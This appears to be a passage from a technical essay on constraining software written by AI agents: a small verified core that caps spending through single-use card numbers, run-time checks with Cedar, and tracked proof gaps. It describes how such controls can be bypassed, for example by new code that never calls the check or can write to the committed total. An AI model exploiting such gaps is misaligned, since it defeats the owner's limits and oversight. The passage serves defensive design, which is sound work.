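The last line requests a single-use card number from the bank that can be charged at most `a`. Every purchase, reservation or subscription needs such a number, so agents can rewrite those features without affecting the proof. The core needs only two more operations. `set_limit` must refuse a limit below `committed`, and `cancel` may subtract an amount only after the bank confirms that the card number was never charged and no longer works. Otherwise, the program could spend the same money twice. All three operations must handle one request at a time.

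If 10 of the 200 daily changes touched the core and 30% of those broke a proof, there would be three repairs a day. They would take six hours even if all three changed the invariant and had to be done one after another. A core this small should change far less often. But the core must run where the other code cannot read the card details or write to `committed`, and the bank becomes part of the trusted base. The proof also no longer covers anything else the owner might care about, so a faulty feature could order the same chair four times as long as the total stayed under the limit.

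*Run-time enforcement* means checking each action just before it happens and blocking it if it would break the rule. The core above does this, and so does Cedar, whose engine took about 10 microseconds for a typical decision in 2024. The check works even if nobody has proved anything about the code that requests the action. But it adds a little work to every action, and faults surface in use, when the owner's purchase fails at the till, instead of before the merge. The program also has to call the check, so if an agent writes a new feature that never calls Cedar, Cedar can't block what the feature does. Run-time enforcement can't prevent some harms at all, either because no single action reveals them, as when a program leaks a password through its timing, or because stopping is itself dangerous, as in an aircraft.

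The remaining choice is to accept the change with its proof broken and record which theorem lost its proof, in which version, who will fix it and by when. Work continues without delay, and if releases still require complete proofs, as Cedar's do, users never run the unproved version. The risk is that the property is false. At 200 changes a day, up to 600 later changes may depend on the fault if it takes three days to find. The unassigned s2n issue shows how easily a temporary gap can stay open. The gate should therefore enforce the deadline, for instance by refusing further edits to the affected function after that date.

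For the guard, it makes sense to block any change to the core until its proofs pass and to allow recorded proof gaps elsewhere. An error in an unproved shopping feature can then waste some of the owner's money but cannot raise the limit.
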